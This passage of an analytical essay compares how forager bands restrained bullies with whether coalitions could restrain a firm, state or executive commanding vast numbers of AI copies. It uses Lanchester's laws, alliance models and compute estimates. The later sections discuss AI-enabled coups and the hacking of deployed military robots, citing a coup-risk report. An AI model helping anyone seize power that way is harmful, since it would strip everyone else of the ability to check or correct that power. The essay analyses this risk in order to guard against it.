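Woodburn limited his general statements to adult men and left out relations between men and women. He thought women in these societies had far more independence than women in most others, but the weapons that made bullying risky belonged to men. Meliou and Ramoglou, in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a 2026 commentary on the article by Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, add that freedom to leave is worth less to someone with small children, poor health or few relatives in other camps. Such a person may also have less influence on group decisions made by consensus.

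The people with fewer means of independence were also the ones equality protected least. This fits Woodburn's account. It also fits Boehm's, because the men in the coalition might not have cared what happened inside another man's household, as when the Utku let Inuttiaq order his wife about. Either way, a system that protects its members from one another may do little for people who are not full members.

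Singh and Glowacki (2022) warn against assuming that even this limited equality was typical. According to Thomson and colleagues, they argue that anthropologists have probably underestimated how many early groups were fairly settled, had ranks and cooperated on a large scale long before farming. Thomson and colleagues began their own work with a worldwide search on status and stratification among hunter-gatherers. The first 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality, though the search terms may have skewed the result. Bands without rulers may therefore have been one of several outcomes, and may have arisen only where conditions were favorable.

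### What follows for the comparison with AI

None of these anthropologists was writing about AI, so applying their dispute to it is an inference. If bands stayed equal mainly because of coalitions, organizing the weaker parties may be enough to restrain a firm or state with powerful AI. Rival companies, governments and citizens would need to agree on what counts as overreach and respond to it early, but they could do so even if they all used the dominant party's systems. If bands stayed equal mainly because their members were independent, an alliance that relied on those systems could fail just when its members needed it.

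Suppose that thirty governments run their hospitals and tax offices on one company's AI, and the company starts dictating policy to them. Although they may all find this intolerable, each has to consider what happens to its hospitals if the company cuts off the service, and the company can promise to spare whichever government backs down first. The !Kung who mocked a good hunter were in a much better position, because they could find other food or move to another camp. The same problem can start even in a village. Wiessner watched a Namibian leader win people back with meat.

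The evidence slightly favors independence over coalitions as the more basic condition for equality. The Hadza seem to have avoided rulers with little organized opposition, and the evidence reviewed here includes no clear case of a people who depended on one person for their living and still kept that person in check. Before any conflict began, an alliance against an AI-empowered agent would then have to give its members another way to get what the agent supplies.

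## When can many weak members beat one strong one?

People who have another source of food can risk defying someone who tries to dominate them, but he may respond with force, and then they must be able to win. In a camp of twenty where one man is twice as strong as anyone else, the other nineteen together have nearly ten times his strength. That helps only if many of them can act at once and enough are willing to. Even if they win, they might then fight each other.

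### Two laws of combat

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how two forces inflict losses on each other. The results depend heavily on whether most of the larger force can fight at once. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, illustrate this with two battles between the Sioux and the US Army. In 1866 two thousand Sioux surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed them all. The next year a thousand Sioux attacked 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians, who had taken cover behind a ring of wagons. The attackers came up a narrow ravine, where the men in front blocked those behind from shooting, while the defenders could all fire at the few in front. After several hours the Sioux withdrew.

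Lanchester's linear law describes fights like the one in the ravine. The same number of people from each side are fighting at any moment, however many each side has, so the fight is a series of duels. A side's fighting strength is then its skill (including its weapons) multiplied by its numbers.

The square law describes fights in which everyone can attack at once. Suppose one side has m fighters of skill a and the other has n fighters of skill b. The first side loses people at the rate b × n, because every surviving enemy is attacking it, and the second loses people at the rate a × m. Dividing one rate by the other and adding up the losses shows that a × m² − b × n² stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, the first side will have survivors when the second has none. Fighting strength is therefore skill multiplied by the square of numbers. Numbers are squared because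 the larger side both lands more blows and spreads the blows it receives over more people.

Johnson and MacKay give an example in which one side is 30 percent more skilled and the other is 20 percent more numerous. Under the linear law the skilled side wins, since 1.3 is more than 1.2. Under the square law the numerous side wins, since 1.2 squared is 1.44, which is more than 1.3. In another example, a hundred fighters face a hundred equals. If everyone fights at once, the two sides destroy each other. But if the first side can fight its enemies in two separate groups of fifty, it loses 13 people to the first group and 16 to the second, and 71 survive. A would-be dominant can gain the same advantage by fighting his opponents one at a time before they combine.

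The square law also changes the risk to each attacker, which may matter more to a leveling coalition than who wins. Johnson and MacKay calculate the chance of dying in a fight to the finish when both sides are equally skilled and one outnumbers the other by k to 1. For a member of the larger side, that chance is 1/k under the linear law and about 1/(2k²) under the square law. At three to one, it is 1 in 3 in a series of duels and about 1 in 18 when everybody fights at once.

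Johnson and MacKay acknowledge that there is little evidence that real battles follow the square law. Land and air battles usually come out closer to the linear law, because an outnumbered force can generally find a narrow pass, stand shoulder to shoulder or otherwise cancel the enemy's advantage. Johnson and MacKay think small raids are different, since one person attacked by three has nobody to stand back to back with. When researchers played recorded calls of strangers to wild chimpanzees, the animals' willingness to approach fitted the square law better than the linear one. A forager coalition against a lone bully is therefore close to the best case for the weak. A bully with a few loyal friends is harder to gang up on, and a government or a company has many defenders.

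### Weapons that strike from a distance

Without weapons, only three or four people can attack a single opponent at once, and each of them is within his reach. Thrown stones, spears and arrows remove both limits. Bingham (1999), in *Human uniqueness*, based a theory of how people came to cooperate with those who were not close relatives on this fact. He argued that early humans became the first animals that could reliably kill or injure their own kind from a distance. A group could then punish an uncooperative member and divide the danger among many punishers, so the risk to each became low enough for ordinary people to take part.

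Okada and Bingham (2008), in *Human uniqueness-self-interest and social cooperation*, make this argument using game theory. An animal usually loses more than it gains by coercing others, since the victim can hurt it. Once weapons make coercion safe enough, joining in benefits the individual immediately in many circumstances, even without kinship or a love of fairness. They think this may be how large-scale human cooperation began.

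Bingham, Souza and Blitz (2013) report in *Social Complexity and the Bow in the Prehistoric North American Record* that when 100 people with projectile weapons attack 10, each attacker runs a hundredth of the risk of a one-on-one duel. When 100 attack one, each runs a ten-thousandth of that risk. This agrees with Johnson and MacKay's figure for fights to the death, where each fighter in an even duel has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and each attacker at three to one has a ninth of that risk, or 1 in 18.

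These numbers apply when everyone attacks together and the target is equally likely to hit any of them. When the !Kung killed /Twi, one man attacked well before the others joined in. By the end the risk to each attacker was tiny, but that had not protected the first man or the people nearby.

Ranged weapons also help the weak even without a coalition. Woodburn argued that among the Hadza, any man, however feeble, could shoot a bully by stealth. Such an attack makes differences in individual strength matter less, while Bingham's mechanism lets many people use their strength together. The two mechanisms are hard to separate in the ethnographies because a poisoned arrow does both.

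Bingham and colleagues look for a test in North American archaeology. For thousands of years people there had used the atlatl, a stick for throwing small spears. An advanced bow had about three times the range, was two to three times as accurate at short distances and was easier to master. Larger and more complex societies appeared in several unconnected places between roughly AD 400 and 1100, apparently soon after the bow arrived. Bingham argues that bigger groups could now police themselves because more people could aim at the same offender. But societies might instead have grown because the bow led to more wars, which reward large groups, or to better hunting. Warfare should have intensified after societies grew complex if Bingham is right, but before if war was the cause. Bingham and colleagues consider the issue still in doubt.

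Even if the theory is right, it explains why groups grew larger but does not by itself explain why nobody ruled them. Bingham and colleagues argue that the majority's power to define an offense depends on most people having access to weapons. If only a few people have them, the same advantage in range helps those few control everyone else.

### How an alliance can form without a plan

Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose built a model in *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* to find out when lasting alliances would appear among unequal fighters. Each member of the group has a fixed fighting ability and an affinity toward every other member, which starts at zero and is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Pairs of members quarrel at random. Every other member notices a quarrel with a certain probability, called awareness, and may then help one side. Members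 are more likely to help those for whom they have a higher affinity. Bystanders sometimes help a person they have no feelings about, and the rate at which they do so represents how aggressive the bystanders are, or how persuasive the people quarreling are.

The two sides then fight. A coalition's strength is the average fighting ability of its members times the square of their number, following Lanchester's square law. If the two sides have strengths S1 and S2, the first wins with probability S1/(S1+S2). Afterward, people who won together like each other more, people on opposite sides like each other less, and all affinities slowly fade toward zero.

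As an example of the strength rule, suppose one member has strength 10 and the others have strength 5 each. The strong member wins a duel against one of them two times in three. The table compares his chances against larger groups under the square law and under the linear law, where strengths simply add up. Both cases use the same formula for the probability of winning.

| Opponents of strength 5 | Their strength, simply added | Strong member wins | Their strength, square law | Strong member wins |
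|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 67% | 5 | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 20 | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 40% | 45 | 18% |
| 5 | 25 | 29% | 125 | 7% |
| 20 | 100 | 9% | 2,000 | 0.5% |

Under the square law, he would need a strength of 2,000, 400 times that of each opponent, to have an even chance against all twenty. No human is 400 times as strong as another, so a united camp could always beat him.

The strong member's best move is therefore to recruit. If he persuades one of five opponents to change sides, the pair has an average strength of 7.5, which multiplied by four gives 30, against 80 for the remaining four opponents. His chance of winning rises from 7 percent to 27 percent. If he wins over a second opponent, it rises to 57 percent. A leveling coalition can lose its advantage after only a few defections, even though the strong member has not become any stronger.

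Gavrilets and colleagues simulated groups of 10, 20 and 30 members whose fighting abilities varied widely. Under some conditions no alliances formed. Small increases in group size, awareness or readiness to intervene then produced a sudden shift to at least one very strong alliance whose members always supported each other. Slower fading of affinities had the same effect. The shift is sudden because members who win together are more likely to help each other next time, which makes them more likely to win again.

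These alliances could still leave the group unequal. Strong and weak members of the same alliance did about equally well, but some alliances could do much better than others, so a group might exchange rule by its strongest member for rule by its largest alliance. In the model, a single alliance could take in everyone only if newcomers inherited most of the social ties of a parent or role model. Larger alliances then won more quarrels and attracted more of the next generation, and within several generations one alliance could include the whole group and share the benefits evenly.

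In some runs, the group-wide alliance fell apart soon after it was complete, because its members had nobody left to fight except each other. The dominant alliance held together fairly well as long as at least one outsider remained. Ronay argues that outside threats make people more willing to accept a domineering leader, but this result suggests that such threats may also hold together the coalition that restrains him. The model cannot show which effect would be larger, since it has no leaders who give orders.

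Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that growing intelligence pushed our ancestors past the threshold, because smarter people would notice more quarrels, remember them longer and attract more allies. They add that it is an open empirical question whether apes and humans fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Larger groups helped the weak in the Gavrilets model but hurt them in a model by Lin and Schank (2022). *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* simulated populations of "hawks", who fight over resources, and "doves", who share with each other but give way to hawks. With the harm from fighting set at twice the value of the prize, standard theory predicts that half the population will be hawks. In simulated groups limited to 12, 16 or 20 members, only 10 to 12 percent were hawks, and the share rose by about two to four percentage points for each additional ten members.

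The models differ because Lin and Schank's has no coalitions, so a larger group doesn't provide more allies. In the Gavrilets model, a bystander is equally likely to notice a quarrel in a group of any size, so a larger group always provides more helpers. That assumption seems unrealistic, since people in a camp of twenty probably know about most quarrels and people in a town do not. If bystanders in larger groups are less likely to notice a quarrel, adding members would help the weak only up to the size at which they can still notice quarrels.

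Lin and Schank also found that hawks did better when more of the young left to join other groups at random. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that moving keeps people free, because the simulated movers could not choose which group to join, as the Hadza can when they move away from a hawk.

### Why the winners may not turn on each other

If three people can remove a fourth, two of them can presumably remove the third, and the stronger of those two can remove the other. A member who thinks ahead might refuse to join a coalition for fear of being its next victim. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, found that this fear can instead keep a coalition together.

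In the simplest version of the model, every member has a known strength, and any group with more than half the total strength can eliminate the rest and divide their resources. Members cannot make binding promises, and eliminated members never return. Each member wants most to avoid elimination, and after that to share with as few others as possible.

A group of two members with unequal strength cannot last, because the stronger has more than half the total and will remove the weaker. In a group of three with strengths 3, 4 and 5, any two could remove the third, but the weaker of the two knows that the stronger would then remove him. The member of strength 3 will therefore refuse to join either of the others, and the member of strength 4 will refuse to join the member of strength 5. The member of strength 5 cannot act alone, since the other two have a combined strength of 7, so all three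 survive.

If a fourth member of strength 10 joins them, the total is 22, and a group needs more than 11 to win. The three original members have 12, so they can remove the newcomer, and they can do it safely because they already know they will be stable without him. He may offer one or two of them a partnership instead, but he is stronger than any two of them combined (the strongest pair has 9), so he could eliminate his partners once the others were gone. Anyone who foresees this will refuse, and the three will remove him.

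If the newcomer's strength is 13 instead, he has more than half of the new total of 25, so no coalition can stop him and he rules alone. At 10 he was certain to be removed, and only a narrow range around 12 separates the two outcomes. The three therefore have good reason to act while he is still at 10, and he has good reason to hide his strength until he reaches 13.

In this model, the three act to increase their own shares, not to defend equality. They would also remove a newcomer of strength 6, who could not dominate them, so that they could divide his share. Rules that protect a harmless member have to come from something other than this self-interest, such as the moral community that Boehm described. In practice, many groups also need their strong members, as the !Kung needed their good hunters.

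The model also leaves out the square law. It adds up the members' strengths, and the stronger side always wins. The Gavrilets rule changes the result in the same example. Members of strengths 3, 4 and 5 have an average strength of 4 and a coalition strength of 36, so they would beat a newcomer of strength 13 about 73 percent of the time. The newcomer would need a strength of 36 to have an even chance. Whether one strong party can rule three weaker ones therefore depends on how their efforts combine as well as on how strong each of them is.

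### Who goes first?

All this assumes that the coalition's members take part. If a group removes a bully, everyone in it benefits, including those who did not help, so each member may hope that the others will do it. Economists call someone who benefits from a joint effort without contributing a free-rider.

The square law makes the problem worse in one way, because later challengers add little to the chance of winning. In the example with a strong member of strength 10, a single challenger of strength 5 has a 33 percent chance of beating him. A second raises the chance to 67 percent and a third to 82 percent, but a fifth raises it only from 89 to 93 percent. The fifth person can reasonably conclude that the others will probably win without him. If everyone reasons this way, nobody joins, and anyone who goes first may be left alone against someone who will probably beat him.

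Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) proposed a solution to this problem in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. In earlier models and most laboratory experiments, people punished offenders individually, without consulting each other, and the costs often exceeded the benefits. In ethnographic accounts, by contrast, people gossip, find out what others think, and hold back unless most of the group would regard the punishment as legitimate.

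Their model puts this into a sequence for groups of 18. First, members signal whether they are willing to punish, and signaling willingness lowers their own payoff. Then each member decides whether to contribute to a joint project. Finally, the members who signaled willingness punish those who did not contribute, but only if enough of them signaled. If the quorum is four and only three have signaled, nobody punishes anyone. The three have a lower payoff from signaling but have avoided a fight they were too few to take on.

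Each punisher loses much less as more people join in. Boyd and colleagues divide a fixed loss by the square of the number of punishers, so each of two punishers loses a quarter of what a lone punisher would, and each of four loses a sixteenth. Together, the four lose a quarter of what one person would have lost alone. The risk to each attacker follows the same pattern under the square law. When they instead kept the total loss constant regardless of the number of punishers, punishment needed to be far more common before it could sustain itself.

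The quorum gives people a reason not to leave the job to others. In a group with exactly four willing punishers and a quorum of four, each one knows that the effort will collapse if he drops out. Against the strong member of strength 10, a fifth challenger adds only about four percentage points to the chance of success if the other four will fight anyway. If the other four have agreed to act only as a group of five, his joining raises that chance from zero to 93 percent.

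A quorum could also attract liars, who signal that they are willing to punish, benefit from the resulting cooperation and then fail to punish. Boyd and colleagues found that the signal has to be burdensome enough that liars lose more by sending it than they gain. They also tested members who contribute to the project but leave the punishing to others. These members can replace those who do neither, but the group then settles into a mixture of these members and punishers.

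In the model, a quorum of four punishers in a group of 18 secured about two-thirds of the gains that higher quorums could achieve. This fits the conversations Wiessner studied among the Ju/'hoansi, where everyone present joined in the criticism in only about a third of cases and nobody punished those who stayed out. One village she described spent months complaining about its leader's secret tea and sugar, and may also have been gauging its support. That is an inference, since the model was not designed for such cases.

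A group with no punishers is also stable in the model, because someone who signals alone loses by it. Boyd and colleagues could explain how punishment spreads when punishers are rare only by assuming that group members were slightly related, at about the level found in real foraging groups, that the quorum was no more than four and that cooperation brought large benefits. When cooperation returned only twice what members put in, punishers could survive once they were common but could not become common. Firms and states have no such kinship to help punishment spread, but unlike the agents in an evolutionary model, they can agree on a quorum in advance.

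The people punished in this model are shirkers, who do not fight back. A would-be dominant does, and he may go after whoever signals first, before there is a quorum. The result in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) is therefore a serious objection, since the ability to punish others is what makes someone a would-be dominant. To protect early signalers, members would need to share their intentions without his finding out, or make the first signals so mild that he could not reasonably retaliate. The !Kung habit of mocking the meat is one such signal, because he may find it hard to punish someone for a joke, especially when everyone is laughing.

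### Bodies, growth and bluff

All of the models also assume that each member has one body. The square law favors the side with more fighters, so a member who could copy himself would benefit from it too. If the member of strength 10 could field four copies of himself, their combined strength would be 160 against the 125 of his five opponents, and he would win 56 percent of the time instead of 7 percent. No hunter can do this, but an AI system can run as many copies as its owner can buy compute for.

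Both models also hold individual strengths fixed. In the Gavrilets model a member who wins a fight gains friends but does not become a better fighter, and in the Acemoglu model nobody's strength changes while the others decide. Real would-be dominants often use what they have already taken to become stronger, so a coalition that waits for a larger quorum may lose more from the delay than it gains from the extra members. Suppose that the strong member's strength doubles every month while his opponents add one person a month, starting with two of strength 5. If a group's power is its members' individual strength times the square of their number, he begins with 10 against their 20. After three months he has 80 against their 125, and after five he has 320 against their 245 and is more likely to win. They would have done best to act after one month, when he had 20 against their 45 and they had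 a 69 percent chance of winning.

The models differ in what members know about each other's strength. In the Acemoglu model everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is, and the argument depends on this. If the three wrongly believe that a newcomer of strength 13 has only 10, they will attack him and lose. If he has 10 and convinces them that he has 13, they will submit to someone they could have removed. In the Gavrilets model people help their friends whether or not they are likely to win. Gavrilets and colleagues warn against applying the model directly to people today, who weigh drawbacks and risks before taking sides. In Boyd and colleagues' model, members know how many others have signaled but nothing about what the target can do. Gossip can supply some of this knowledge in a camp, where people have watched each other hunt and fight for years.

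The square law may also stop applying. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that this is how equality ended when the first states arose. In their account, once a few people could control weapons, information or food, a coalition's size mattered much less than who held those resources, and differences in fighting ability became far larger than anything found in nature.

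## Does AI keep strengths close enough?

A hunter who wanted more fighters on his side had to persuade people, who could later change their minds. The owner of an AI system can simply buy more copies, and so gain the advantage in numbers that the weak had under the square law.

### What 30 percent can do

Suppose the world's fighting force consists entirely of copies of one AI system flying identical drones, and that one actor commands 30 percent of it and seven others command 10 percent each. Under the square law, the large actor has a strength of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and each small one has 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the large actor fights the seven one at a time, they bring a total of 0.07 against its 0.09, and it beats them all. If they fight together, their shares add up before the squaring, and their strength is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

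The table shows who wins under each of the two combat laws and how much force the winner has left, in percentage points of the original total.

| How the seven fight | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Large actor wins, 14 points left | Large actor and its third opponent destroy each other |
| Three together, four stay out | Draw | Draw |
| Four together, three stay out | Alliance wins, 26 points left | Alliance wins, 10 points left |
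| All seven together | Alliance wins, 63 points left | Alliance wins, 40 points left |

Under the linear law, the seven would stop the large actor even without communicating, because each destroys as much of its force as it loses. Under the square law, whether they unite matters more, so an actor with 30 percent has a strong reason to spend effort keeping the others apart.

If fighting only destroys force, the seven could still win after a slow start. After beating four of them separately, the large actor would have 22 points left, and the last three would have 30 between them. But chips and data centers can be taken over. If the first of the seven surrenders and gives up its computers, the large actor has 40 points against 60. If a second surrenders, it has 50 against 50, so the others have to combine before that happens.

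The large actor also has no free-riders, since it can set all its copies to work at once, at least while the copies obey. So one actor with 30 percent is probably stronger than three allies with 10 percent each.

### Contests the square law may not describe

Drone battles may come close to the fights Lanchester described, but cyber conflict probably does not. Copies of one AI system searching the same program will tend to find the same flaws, so a second thousand copies would add less than the first thousand. A single exploitable flaw can let a small attacker into many computers. A repair that one ally writes can protect all the others once they install it, but if the allies' networks connect, an attacker may need to get past only the worst-defended ally. It is hard to say which of these effects would matter most.

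A cyberattack can also add to the attacker's force instead of just destroying the target's. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes how a small group with powerful hacking systems might take control of the robots and autonomous weapons that a state's military has already deployed. In the example above, this would work like a surrender, with every point that changes sides widening the gap by two.

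Persuasion is even less like a battle, because rival persuaders don't eliminate each other and people have only so many hours a day to listen. The hundredth copy making the same case to the same official probably adds almost nothing. But if the large actor persuades two of the seven to join it, it again has 50 points against 50, without fighting anyone.

### Why one actor might pull far ahead

Davidson and colleagues give the most detailed argument that the gaps in strength will become too large to bridge. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense. In 2025, many researchers thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Only a few organizations develop the most advanced AI, and rising costs or a government takeover could leave even fewer. Once AI is better than people at AI research,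 the leading project can improve its methods much faster than its rivals. Its chief executive, or the officials in charge of it, might then keep the newest systems to themselves, citing security or productivity. Davidson and colleagues call this exclusive access. In the extreme case, one person has millions of superhuman AI systems working for him, and nobody else has any nearly as good.

The figure of millions comes from a calculation by Davidson and colleagues. They start from a forecast that the largest AI company in 2030 will have computing power equal to about 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Each H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they assume it does useful work 40 percent of the time, which gives the company roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI needed as much computing power as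 a brain to match a person, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of the AI around the clock. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end, or even higher, is more likely.

The range is this wide because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. This uncertainty matters far less to a coalition of AI companies than to people who have no AI of their own. If every company's systems need the same computing per copy, a company with a tenth of another's chips can run a tenth as many copies, whatever the brain's true figure is. For people without AI, the uncertainty matters because 10 billion copies would outnumber humanity.

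Copies could also multiply very quickly. In a paper summarized in 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), Shane Legg and others at Google DeepMind describe a scenario in which 1,000 copies of a human-level system grow tenfold every year, reaching 100 million after five years. They mainly argue that growth in computing could produce superintelligence this way even if no single copy ever got smarter than a person, though they also list six obstacles.

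At this growth rate, the length of the followers' delay determines how many of them must ally to outnumber the leader. Suppose every developer follows the same tenfold curve, but some are later. A follower three months behind has 56 percent as many copies as the leader, so two such followers together outnumber it. At six months behind, each has 32 percent, and it takes four. At nine months behind, each has 18 percent, and it takes six. If the followers fall further behind, a coalition that was once big enough may become too small without losing any members. With slower growth, the same delays would matter much less.

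### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

The argument for a runaway leader depends on AI improving AI. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers expected fully automated research to rapidly accelerate progress, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of the software researchers already used. AI companies have since published figures that can be compared with both views.

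Google's evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development seems mixed. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although some components of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved. In late November, after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build their successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

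Both could be true. AI can write most of the code without making a project much faster if the slow part is waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next. The figures in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) fit this explanation. The share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, but around 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Google also had an incentive to show in a safety report that a risk was under control, and to make its progress look impressive in an interview. The report deserves more weight because it describes a formal assessment, though it came out before most of the Gemini 4 releases.

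OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help finished an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 percent to 35 percent. The agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 of AI a day, and that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

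Doubling agents' success rate need not double the pace of research, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a laboratory's work consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, agents instantly did the 46 percent they can finish, and people did the rest at their usual speed. The work would go 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast, compared with 1.3 times at March's success rate. If agents instead finished 79 percent of the tasks, as they do for monitoring training runs, the work would go 4.8 times as fast. The gain stays small for a long time and then climbs steeply as the last human tasks disappear, so today's modest speed-up is weak evidence about the next few years. The calculation leaves out the help agents give on tasks they don't finish and the time experiments take to run.

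Faster research puts followers further behind in time only if the leader speeds up more than they do. Google and OpenAI both use their own AI to speed up research, and neither seems to be pulling away from the other. But even an equal speed-up can hurt followers. If everyone's progress doubled in pace, a follower that stayed six months behind would lack what used to be a year's worth of progress. Followers would have to halve their delay to keep the capability gap the same.

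Measuring the speed-up may also become harder. METR, a research group that tests AI models, evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that these skills are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Because the evaluations covered only public models, a company with a better unreleased model could have a larger lead than any published comparison shows.

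### How far behind the followers are

Among American developers, the lead has changed hands often, and a company that falls well behind can catch up within months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability when they came out, the second by four points. In August 2026, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, Google's best models were about 15 points behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI on the same index, and outside the top 15. Since the Gemini 4 releases in October and November, Google has again been one of the three companies with the strongest public models.

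Chinese developers have also stayed close. They make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and these models are some months behind the American leaders. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Michael Parekh (2026) estimates that the American lead was three to six months until recently and is now nine. He attributes the earlier, smaller gap to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers just outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own. In November, Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three. His figures are one commentator's estimates, but the change he describes is plausible. If he is right, the gap between leader and follower depends partly on whether the leader leaves these channels open.

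The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, examines one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures of the cooling equipment to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use. They combined this with Huawei's sales figures to estimate that the buildings contained about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei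 Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Under the square law, a side with a fourteenth as many copies would need each copy to be 196 times as effective to match the other side. Under the linear law, each would need to be 14 times as effective. A single site is a poor measure of a country, though. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese data centers match or slightly exceed Horinger. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to nearly 700,000 H100s, which is still less than Colossus 2 has on its own.

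Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts it at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the size of Horinger. But the November restrictions that Parekh describes partly target rented chips, and a coalition member that rents its computing power can lose it just when it needs it.

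Chinese chip factories could close the gap only slowly. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Export controls limit Huawei's access to the advanced memory that AI chips need. A longer report from Epoch AI projects that China's own memory production will grow quickly by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips will get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China's domestic supply, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, note that China is building electric power on an enormous scale, which could help narrow the gap. Electricity can make up for inefficient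 chips, but only if China has enough of them.

A follower can therefore be close in model quality but far behind in the number of copies it can run. Chinese developers stayed within months of the best American models with far fewer chips, because training one good model takes much less computing than running it in huge numbers. Open-weight models also help with quality, since anyone can download a nearly leading system, but the number of copies they can run still depends on their chips. If fights between AI-empowered agents depend on numbers, the gap in chips is the more worrying one. The United States has other large owners of chips, though, and SpaceX, which owns the largest data center, is not among the three companies with the strongest public models. As long as the most chips and the best models belong to different companies, any one of them will find it harder to outmatch the rest.

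### Stronger than whom?

We can't tell from these gaps alone whether a leveling coalition could work, because a would-be dominant only has to be stronger than the others who can actually combine against it. If five of the seven smaller actors in the example stay out, the seven still have 70 percent of the world's force between them, but the large actor faces only two and wins with 22 points left. It could reach this position without buying any chips, because the five might depend on it for computing power, distrust each other, or hope to make a deal with it.

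Coups have often worked this way. Davidson and colleagues point out that some have succeeded with only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Those battalions only had to outmatch the troops who did intervene.

The same reasoning applies to China and the United States. If an American company or government tried to rule everyone else, Chinese developers would be among the few outsiders with enough AI to help resist it. Restrictions that keep China behind protect Americans against Chinese domination, but they also weaken a possible member of the coalition against an American attempt at domination. This is an inference from the measurements above, and it doesn't establish which danger is greater. But a large American lead over China and a safe balance of power among American companies are separate goals, and a person could reasonably want only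 one of them.

The gap in power between people inside a company or government can be enormous even when the leading organizations are equally strong. Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project is developing the most advanced AI, but still serious if several are about equally capable. An executive who alone can use the newest system has a workforce of AI copies that no colleague can match, and rival companies' systems protect those colleagues only if the rivals find out and decide to act. The measurements compare companies and countries, so they cannot detect this gap.

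## Does leaving still check a dominant?

People too weak to fight a would-be dominant may still be able to walk away from him. Leaving was often easier for foragers, who lost little by moving camp. George Silberbauer, an anthropologist who worked among the San, concluded that people who belong to a band by choice also follow its decisions by choice. Thomson and colleagues, who quote him, think the prospect of desertion held back would-be chiefs.

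People who leave a bully escape his control and deprive him of their support. Suppose a hunter in a camp of 25 starts giving orders and three families, 15 people in all, move away. He now has fewer people to command, fewer hunters to feed him when his luck is bad and fewer allies in a quarrel. If the others follow, he can command only his own household. Wiessner thought in the 1970s that constant movement in and out of San camps kept any central figure from gaining much power over group decisions.

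The !Xun who settled down, and then acquired leaders, had lost this remedy. Thomson and colleagues, citing the anthropologist Hitchcock, add that settled groups had to find new ways to end serious conflicts because the two sides could no longer move apart. A person with the authority to resolve other people's quarrels is well placed to become a ruler, though that step is an inference. Other things also changed for the !Xun when they settled, so their case can't show how much the loss of mobility mattered by itself. In a model, we can vary how hard it is to leave while keeping everything else the same.

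### How a leader becomes a despot

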